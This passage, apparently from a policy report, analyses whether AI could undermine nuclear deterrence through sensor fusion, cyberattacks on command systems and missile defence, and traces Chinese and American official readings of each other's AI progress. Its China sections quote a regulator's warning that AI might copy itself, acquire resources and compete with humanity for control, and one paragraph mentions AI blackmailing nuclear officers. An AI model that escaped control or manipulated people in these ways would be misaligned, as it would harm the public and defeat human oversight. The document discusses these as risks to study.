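Edward Geist makes the strongest technical claim against such a strike in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, on which Fearon draws. The attacker must combine readings from many kinds of sensor into one picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues that no machine, however intelligent, could compute the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing.

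If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to match their lists of detections. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. Algorithms can match two lists without trying every combination, but no known algorithm always finds the best match quickly for three or more long lists.

An attacker might manage with a good approximation, so this kind of difficulty does not rule out a successful attack. Geist's point about missing information is stronger, because a better computer can't find a submarine in the data if no sensor has picked it up.

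Fearon also stresses that nobody could test a whole first strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a first strike happens once and depends on thousands of uncertain steps. The attacker could test parts of it, such as tracking its own submarines or predicting when a rival's submarines would return to port. But it could not rehearse hitting every target within minutes, and it would not know which decoys the rival was saving for a war.

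Even a superintelligence could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. Submarine captains could choose their routes the same way, though this would not help against a drone already following the submarine. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the Americans, Russians and Chinese could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

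### Disabling command and control

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. Nuclear forces depend on networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the crews. Some leaders have bunkers hundreds of metres underground, but they would still need these networks to order retaliation. The interview with Rodriguez describes a cyberattack on these networks as perhaps the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation.

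Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older armed forces by hacking, even before the systems were widely used. He therefore believes a lead of only a few months could be decisive.

Fearon proposes keeping nuclear systems off other networks (an air gap) and using strong encryption with codes printed on paper. He also points out that the effects of a cyberattack on command systems would last only until the defender repaired them, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are old technology. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and nobody can directly hack a warhead that has no network connection.

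An air gap does not fully protect a network. Stuxnet reached Iran's Natanz plant, which had no connection to the internet, though it broke only some of the centrifuges. Malware for a first strike would have to work almost everywhere within the same few minutes, and the attacker could not test it on the real network without risking discovery. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could blackmail or brainwash the officers who control the weapons, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

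Pimpale makes the more modest claim that AI could undermine trust in early-warning systems. Several nuclear powers may launch their missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos has shown that AI can discover weaknesses in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not take over a warning system outright but might confuse or delay one. Leaders who no longer trusted their sensors might hesitate during a real attack or fire because of a false alarm.

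Some ways of protecting the deterrent would also make accidents more likely. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government worried about assassination by drones might let more people order one. It might also build a "dead hand" system, which would fire automatically unless someone kept sending it a coded instruction to wait. A weaker state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and risk a nuclear winter. These measures might deter a deliberate attack, but a single rogue officer or technical fault could start a nuclear war.

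### Near-perfect missile defence

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome the difficulty of building a shield against a large missile attack, partly by having robot factories make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 weapons. Many of those were slow drones, and none was nuclear. An equally effective defence against 1,500 nuclear warheads would let 15 through.

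Missiles have usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In Pimpale's illustration, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for whichever state leads in AI. He then lowers the interceptor's cost to $100,000, which makes defence cheaper than attack, but this is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

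Even a tenfold saving looks difficult. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made both free, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold saving would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there, because production includes office work and parts such as satellite star trackers cost far more than their materials.

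Fearon thinks a nuclear power could get around almost any missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and weapons can arrive by sea or in smugglers' trucks. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there. But hiding a nuclear bomb in a rival's city to restore deterrence would be dangerous too, because it might cause a war if the rival found it.

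Fearon says that AI would need to make possible either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. A government might instead hope to combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 1,000 warheads and a defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, five would get through. They could still destroy five cities, and that prospect would deter almost any leader who was not already desperate. However, the combination would require much less of AI than perfecting either the strike or the defence.

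### Whether the defender could adapt in time

Fearon's argument relies heavily on countermeasures, so it assumes that a threatened state has time to adopt them. In his view, history suggests that such a state will respond, and few leaders would see enough benefit in a first strike to gamble on one before the threatened state has responded.

In Winter-Levy's view, the outcome depends on how quickly a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage and how quickly its rivals can adapt. If the rivals are slower, they will be vulnerable for a time. It also matters whether they can see the change coming. They would notice thousands of new satellites or underwater sensors, but they might not notice a program that suddenly made much better use of data the United States already collected.

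Suppose new software lets a state track its rival's missile trucks after one year. If the rival finds out after two years and needs three more to respond, it is vulnerable for four years. If the state instead needs satellites that take six years to build, and the rival notices after one year and needs the same three to respond, the rival is ready two years before the satellites are. But if AI cut the building time to two years, the rival would be vulnerable for two years. These invented figures show why Fearon's argument is weaker for secret software than for large construction projects.

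Submarines take particularly long to replace. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century. The US Navy would not yet have sent out the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but detection technology would already be about fifty years ahead of what the Navy could have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

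Past defenders had more time to respond to a rival's new technology. The US Air Force took nearly four years after Sputnik to put half its bombers on short alert, and Soviet engineers could plan their response to Reagan's proposed missile shield for the mid-1990s. Neither country faced a rival whose technology was improving as fast as Pruet and colleagues imagine.

A defender could also respond more quickly and cheaply by sending more submarines to sea, scattering its mobile launchers and building decoys. Pimpale argues that a state behind in AI would lose a long competition in spending, because each new silo would cost more than the missile or interceptor that defeated it. Netting and dummy trucks seem less likely to cost more than the weapons used to defeat them.

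The attacker would face delays too. As Winter-Levy points out, armed forces rarely adopt a technology as fast as engineers invent it, and they would be especially careful with an operation in which one mistake could destroy their country.

Fearon is probably right that a large nuclear power could keep enough weapons to make attacking it extremely risky. But if AI improved very quickly, the state might have to rely on the measures it could adopt fastest, such as firing on warning or giving more officers the power to launch. These would make it safer from a planned attack but increase the risk of an accidental war.

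### How large and how fast a shift to expect

The RAND contributors disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Miles Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. A defence planner who accepted Brundage's date would have to start protecting submarines at once, but Kreps's estimate might leave time to wait for the next generation of ships.

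Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts, none of whom was confident of being able to predict what would happen. Pruet and colleagues write that the case for AI speeding up science was growing stronger, but that in February 2026 there were very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project them. This admission is more credible because they work for a company that sells AI and could gain from high expectations.

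Like Burdette and Demelash, Pruet and colleagues think a state that is behind in AI would have more reason to attack if AI advanced abruptly than if it advanced gradually. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good at a few things and ordinary at others. Their example is cybersecurity, where AI was improving rapidly.

Such an uneven advance matters because an attacker would need several abilities at once. A model that excels at finding software faults might help an attacker confuse a warning system, but this does not show that the model could find a submarine or cross an air gap. Tests of programming or mathematics are even weaker evidence of ability at these tasks, and they cannot measure how quickly an armed force would use what a model discovered. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect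 would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it.

The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about particular parts of a nuclear deterrent, especially warning and communications, than about a rival suddenly gaining a strategic monopoly. But a government would also have to consider the models its rival kept secret and how fast they were improving, so the known limits of today's systems might not reassure it for long.

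### Acting on a false belief

A leader who wrongly believed that a rival's AI made a disarming strike possible could attack to prevent one. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or on what it will do, than on what decision-makers believe about it. Brundage warns that if a state thought a rival was close to having AI that could instantly neutralise the state's deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. He calls this pre-emptive war, but in this report's terms it would be preventive.

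The nuclear example in the first section shows roughly how certain such a leader would have to be. In that example, war brings a loss of 0.6, and leaders who value subjection at −0.3 attack if they are sure that their position will collapse. If they are unsure, the calculation uses their own estimate of the chance of collapse and does not include the rival's real capability. They attack only when that estimate is above about 69 per cent. The threshold falls to about 26 per cent if they value subjection at −1 because they expect a conqueror to do far worse than take the disputed prize.

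Mueller therefore advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could control the message, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Progress in AI is harder to track than missiles, which can be seen and counted, because it is often hidden in code, data and private computer centres. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends developing AGI faster and more openly. Governments could follow one another's published test results and use of computing power, and AGI might eventually help them predict how a rival would react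 in a crisis.

Satellites calmed American fears of a missile gap, which partly supports her, but clear photographs of missiles in Cuba started a crisis. Better information reassures a government only if it shows less danger than the government feared, and evidence that a rival really was close to neutralizing its deterrent would alarm it.

Faster development would also give a threatened state less time to protect its weapons, and Fearon's argument depends on the state having that time. Brundage has a similar worry about speed, that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A fast race would be safer only if the rivals were open with each other, and Kreps concedes that each would have reason to hide its progress. She calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not.

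## How China has read American AI, 2016–2026

Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI. This applies above all to China, America's nearest rival in AI. Chinese leaders have said a lot publicly about AI, but very little about what they would do if an American company came close to superintelligence.

Press reports often treat four Chinese fears as one. Officials worry that foreigners will use AI to attack China's infrastructure, such as its power and banking networks, and to turn citizens against the Communist Party. They also fear that China's economy and armed forces will fall behind, and some fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. These fears call for different responses. A government can respond to the threat of hacking with better defences and to the risk of falling behind with more investment. The fear of losing control is a reason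 to talk to Washington, because it applies to Chinese systems as much as American ones. Beijing would have a motive for a preventive attack only if it feared falling so far behind that China could no longer protect itself.

The Chinese sources also differ in authority. A speech by President Xi Jinping sets the line for other officials. A minister's signed article shows what his ministry wants, and commentaries in the Party press carry less authority. Scholars and company executives can speak more freely, but they may know little about what the leadership thinks.

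### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China over two thousand years ago. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

Chinese military researchers regularly linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Xiao writes that the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

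At the time, this view exaggerated how close American companies were to their government. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. Chinese officers were used to companies that had to help the state when asked, and may have assumed the same of American ones. That assumption has since become more reasonable. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that a rival could believe the companies and the government were closely linked even if the links were weak. If Beijing believed this, an American company's promise to use its AI peacefully would reassure it only as much as the same promise from the American government.

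Xiao's finding concerns military researchers, who do not decide policy and who gain funds and attention when a foreign technology looks important. The government itself responded in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered factories, hospitals, courts and city traffic as well as defence. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and proposed training people and building an industry in response.

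In 2018 the computer-vision specialist Tieniu Tan lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI's "innovative development and social impact". The lecture, translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, had a subject that treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. The government's largest recent programme, "AI Plus", takes the same approach. According to Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese official texts, its 2025 blueprint covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. He describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the whole economy and everyday life, rather than a single funding programme or technology project.

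Chinese officials had clearly warned about loss of control by 2025, when the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, wrote in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It could then end up "competing with humanity for control", as translated in a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint (2026). The regulator did not single out American systems.

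### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Ten days later China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, reported that people in the industry were calling it a "cyber nuclear weapon"-grade security model. The newspaper expected the model to hurt some Chinese security firms in the short run, but saw an opportunity for those with models of their own. It expected future competition in information security to be a race between security models.

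In a speech in June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, used the nuclear comparison to argue that China needed its own weapon, a system for cyber attack and defence. He then promoted his company's product (Trivium China, *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"*, 2026). He had an obvious commercial interest in the threat, much as the US Air Force had an interest in the missile gap.

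Li Yan (2026) wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough, together with the concentration of power in a few technology giants, might intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely reported to be part of the Ministry of State Security. The article appeared in English on a site aimed at foreign readers and presented China as a constructive force, so it is better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of its private alarm.

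The government's behaviour is more informative. According to Mint, the government reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, said it had done so. If the company's claim is even roughly right, the lead that caused the alarm lasted about four months. The Soviet Union also copied American computers, but took years to produce machines compatible with IBM's.

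By June the *People's Daily* (2026), the Party's main newspaper, was calling AI a "key variable" for national security, though the article's title presented security as serving development.

### Xi's speech in July

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July, Xi listed questions that he said humanity could not avoid. Two academics, Ai and Zhu (2026), quote them in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*. He asked how people should live with machines once they begin to think, how safety can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with technology that challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit as the gap between countries widens.

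Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He then said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Mint interpreted the second remark as criticism of American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The first of these statements expresses a fear that AI will escape everyone's control, and the second a fear that the United States will hold China back. Xi did not combine these fears into a claim that American AI was itself the danger.

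His practical proposals were about access. *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that 29 countries signed up at the conference as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization. China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It would make little sense for Chinese leaders to spread the technology so widely if they thought that AI as such was too dangerous to develop, but they could still privately fear one very advanced American system.

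### Chen Yixin's article

The most detailed official account of the threat came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. On 13 September he published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's journal. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers. In Cowhig's translation, he also said that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, driven by innovation and with security as the baseline.

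Chen listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ (2026) reprinted in Chinese.

| Chen's risk | His examples | The fear behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts | Subversion of Party rule |
| Cyberattack | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Attack on infrastructure |
| Theft and leaks of secrets | Foreign spies' data mining; Chinese users of foreign AI | Espionage, which overlaps with several fears |
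| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls, closed models | Economic lag |
| Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility | Disorder at home |
| Change in warfare | The American and Israeli war with Iran | Military lag |

Chen put political security first. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and he warned that "hostile forces" could make political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, relaying a New York Times report, gives an example from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution: a fake video of Xi making an announcement could spread quickly and cause chaos before anyone corrected it. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

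This fear has no close parallel in the American debate about Soviet or Chinese bombs. AI could threaten the Party's survival without threatening China's, even if it isn't superintelligent. Beijing has already responded by extending its censorship to chatbots.

Chen named the two American models under his second risk, writing that they marked a "disruptive upgrade" in the contest between hackers and defenders, in which AI would attack AI. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a report on a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. The company said two of the group's members were undergraduates in Hunan.

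The article describes the OpenAI and Anthropic models as products of private companies, but Chen went straight from them to discussing what "some countries and organisations" could now do. His phrasing resembles the way Xiao says military researchers wrote about AlphaGo.

On the sixth risk, Chen wrote that the side whose algorithms gave it finer perception, better judgement and more precise strikes would control the battlefield. He said the war with Iran showed AI moving from a supporting to a key role in combat. Chinese officers had drawn a similar lesson about computers from the Gulf War of 1991. The war with Iran was also a preventive one, against a state trying to advance in a dangerous technology, but Chen used it only as an example of how armed forces use AI.

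None of the six risks is loss of human control. Shorouk News (2026), carrying a report from the French agency AFP, noted that Chen did not raise existential risks or a need to slow down, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) noted that he did not raise human extinction. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) emphasised the hostile use of AI. In Chen's account, the danger came mostly from people who would use the technology against China.

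Chen's remedies were mainly domestic. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists Party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI security, better early warning, new laws, and research into chips and software that China could make itself. He also wanted more international cooperation. Most of these measures would give security officials more to supervise, so Chen had a reason to describe the threat broadly. But he did not present American AI as a danger that China might have to stop by force, though his article would have been a natural place to do so.

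### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September, the day before Chen's article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI innovation as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War method of holding back a rival. The Party newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to a second report in Mint.

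Beijing was rejecting a call for caution that depended on holding China back. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China further. American companies could then go more slowly because China would be going more slowly still. A government worried about falling behind would refuse that offer even if it agreed completely with Amodei about the dangers of AI, so the refusal doesn't show how Beijing would answer a proposal that limited both sides equally.

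The same day, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its safety framework. It focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and on AI in robots. It also identified "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but its publication strongly suggests that the agency was not trying to dismiss the subject as American propaganda.

The foreign ministry and the regulator also had different jobs, which probably explains most of the contrast between their statements. The ministry was answering an American who wanted to restrict China, while the regulator was advising Chinese companies.

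### The talks with Trump

In July, the two governments planned their first formal consultations on AI safety since Trump's return to office, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). They were to meet in September to look for common approaches to the risks of the most advanced models. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing approached the talks "from an adversarial perspective" and would not trade away political security or control of its data. His reading fits Chen's article, which came out less than two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet.

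The leaders met in Washington later that month. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement on regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. According to the American account, both sides agreed to call the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement, in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

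"AI" covers factories, training courses and chip sales, all of which China wanted to discuss, while "super intelligence" suggests talks about a single dangerous technology in which the United States is ahead. The difference in names may still reflect only diplomatic taste, and Beijing did say that it valued Washington's use of the term.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts of the meeting. Trump said the next day that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little.

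The point about military decisions partly repeated an earlier agreement. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both promises concern how armed forces use AI and don't limit how powerful a model either country may build. China also gives up little by making them, since the Party has no wish to hand decisions about war to a machine. The talks show that Beijing is willing to discuss shared risks, but they reveal little about how it would react if an American project pulled far ahead.

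### "Intelligence explosion" in a Party journal

The strongest Chinese warning about superhuman AI appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal for officials, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to a summary by jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest statement about existential risk in an outlet that authoritative.

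The translation "intelligence explosion" is disputed. Some Chinese readers take the original phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean only very rapid progress, without the feedback loop AI researchers mean by an explosion. The warning about human survival is the same under either translation, but the expected speed of progress differs. A government that expects a feedback loop has to decide earlier whether to act.

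*Qiushi* had covered AI in a calmer tone that summer. A 15 July commentary under the pen name Wen Ping was titled, in Chinese, "Let technology always remain humanity's tool". It opens by describing AI as a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation, in a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism (2026).

The November article went further, although in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had already described AI competing with humanity for control. The idea had moved from a regulator's technical guidance to the Party's theoretical journal, where many more officials would read it. Publication there makes the subject respectable without making every sentence government policy. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

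This concern was about a danger to everyone, whichever country's AI caused it. A Chinese leader who took it seriously might want joint safety rules, stricter tests for Chinese companies or, in an extreme case, a halt to American projects that seemed out of control. Wanting such a halt would be a reason for sabotage whatever America's intentions. No Chinese official is known to have suggested it.

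### Following fast, or starting to believe in AGI

Most specialists have long thought that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology and aims to stay close behind the leaders in the field. Sheehan makes this case in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews. He says that Xi sees AI as "an across-the-board enabler" of industries. In his view, Americans ask whether each new result means that AGI is close, while Chinese leaders look at the evidence without that conclusion already in mind. He also says that Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology.

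People at the Chinese companies say, sometimes with regret, that they are in fact fast followers. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks from a January 2026 conference, where Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that once someone proves a method can work, Chinese teams are confident of reproducing it within months. He thought too few people in China were willing to try something nobody had done. He also called the country's difficulty in making advanced chips a main constraint.

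Following the Americans has advantages beyond lower cost. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect the Americans to do the hard work on safety and security, which they can borrow. Some Chinese engineers told the Wall Street Journal that an AI catastrophe felt distant because they still trailed the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab added that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

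Yet Chorzempa also thinks that Chinese firms believe in AGI, and in AI that improves itself, more than most outsiders realise. A leaked transcript of a meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. In July Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told his staff that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, and billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's own impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI, but not superintelligence, seriously.

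Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect it to arrive suddenly, through rapid advances in software. She links these expectations to each country's strengths and shortages, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips. Someone who expects slow change has little reason to fear that one American data centre will decide everything in a few months, but might also be slow to notice if it did.

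There is therefore clearer evidence that the companies have changed than that the leadership has. Executives need investors and talented staff, and claiming to be building AGI attracts both. Still, leaders rely on such people for technical advice, and Clark's warning about advisers who persuade a government that AGI will transform the world applies in Beijing as well as Washington.

How safe fast following looks also depends on the pace of progress. If China is always six months behind and some measure of AI capability doubles every year, the American lead is a factor of about 1.4. If the measure doubles every four months, the lead is a factor of 2.8, and if AI research speeds up until it doubles every month, the lead is a factor of 64. A policy of copying within half a year could therefore look safe for a long time and then suddenly stop looking safe.

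### No public call to stop American superintelligence

None of these official texts treats American superintelligence as a threat to China's survival that China must stop. Xi and the regulator warned about control of AI in general. Chen named American models, but as tools for hackers. *Qiushi* raised the possibility of human extinction without blaming it on the United States. The response in every case was some mix of regulation, defence, self-reliance and talks.

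Patell and Guest consider a rival that fears the United States will use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy its independence. Such a rival might doubt that this kind of advantage is technically possible, that the United States is about to obtain one, or that the United States would want to use it this way. Each of these doubts gives the rival less reason to attack.

Chinese officials show little doubt about American hostility. Chen wrote of "hostile forces", and the foreign ministry has spoken of attempts to hold China back. They also admit an American lead. Chen mentioned US advantages in theory, model design and computing power. But nothing in their public statements suggests that they expect AI to cancel China's nuclear deterrent or let one country dictate to all the others. Sheehan doubts it too, and told Thompson that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept.

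This makes the current position less stable than it looks. A Chinese leader who became convinced that a decisive advantage was possible would already accept much of the rest of the argument. American officials who say publicly that superintelligence will settle the contest are giving Chinese leaders reason to believe in such an advantage, whether or not they mean to.

### What the public texts may hide

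Chinese leaders could be more worried than they admit, because they have several reasons to hide it. An official who said that American AI threatened China's survival would be conceding that China was losing. The official would also strengthen the American case for chip controls by agreeing that AI was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. And a government planning sabotage would not want to warn its target.

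China has concealed its real view of an American weapon before. Public contempt for the atomic bomb was useful to Mao while he could do nothing about it. In 1946 he told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the bomb was a "paper tiger", but less than nine years later he decided to build one.

China's secret assessments of American AI could also be milder than what its ministers publish. Andropov's warning to the KGB in 1981 was more alarming than what he told an ally soon afterwards, and a Chinese minister may likewise exaggerate a danger in a signed article to get a larger budget or more control over companies.

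The silence about superintelligence is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Chinese leaders privately see superintelligence as a threat they might have to stop by force, and only one chance in five that an official would say so in print if they did. The absence of any such statement should then lower the analyst's estimate to about 17 per cent. Silence would matter much more if Beijing had a strong reason to speak, as Moscow did in 1969, when its hints about a strike helped bring China to the negotiating table. Beijing would have such a reason if it wanted to deter an American project by threatening it, because Washington would have to learn of the threat somehow.

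China's actions are harder to fake than its published articles, and so far they mostly fit the aim of catching up. It has spent heavily on chips, spread AI through its industries and pressed its companies to match Mythos. Its rapid nuclear expansion is consistent with either that aim or fear of American superintelligence, since a larger force would be harder to disarm with the help of AI. But commercial satellites had photographed hundreds of new missile silos in China's western deserts by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so such fear is unlikely to have been the original reason for building them.

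## How the United States has read Chinese AI, and what officials chose in exercises

Chinese officials have said little about what they would do if an American company neared superintelligence. American officials have openly tried to keep China behind since 2022, mainly by restricting the chips it can buy, but their stated reasons have varied. They have described Chinese AI as a military danger, a commercial rival and, occasionally, a competitor in a race to AGI. How they would respond to a Chinese lead is harder to know, so RAND and other organisations have run exercises in which people act out a response.

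### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips without permission. The department said China could use such chips to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make its military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to abuse human rights.

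These are mostly familiar uses of computers. Weapons designers, for example, simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers. Nothing on the department's list required AGI, and the rule came out seven weeks before ChatGPT.

The policy also had a broader aim. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Keeping chips out of Chinese missiles would not require the largest possible lead, so the United States was using the controls both to deny China a weapon and to outcompete its AI industry.

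The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, traces this combination to 2021 and 2022. In its account, people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China. The policy then combined a defensive aim, slowing China, with an offensive one, helping American companies reach AGI. This account explains Sullivan's speech better than it explains the Commerce Department's list of military uses.

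The original rule had a large gap because it covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered China versions that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. Commerce closed the gap a year later, after Chinese companies had bought many of these chips.

The controls were preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, but they did not involve force. Economic denial can still be dangerous. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked that December. But Japan's leaders faced a deadline because their navy was going to run out of fuel, while China could keep using the chips it had and work on making its own.

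### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and data centres, and the highest priority for AI projects in defence procurement. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

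The commission's position was closer to the survival reading than anything in the 2022 rule, because the commission assumed there was a single goal that one country would reach first. It still recommended outbuilding China rather than attacking it.

The scientists who urged the original Manhattan Project feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Germany never came close, but the Americans learned this only late in the war. The commission's case had a similar weakness, because it offered little evidence that Beijing had a crash programme for AGI. Most specialists thought China was trying to stay close behind the United States and spread AI through its own economy.

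Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI and government data.

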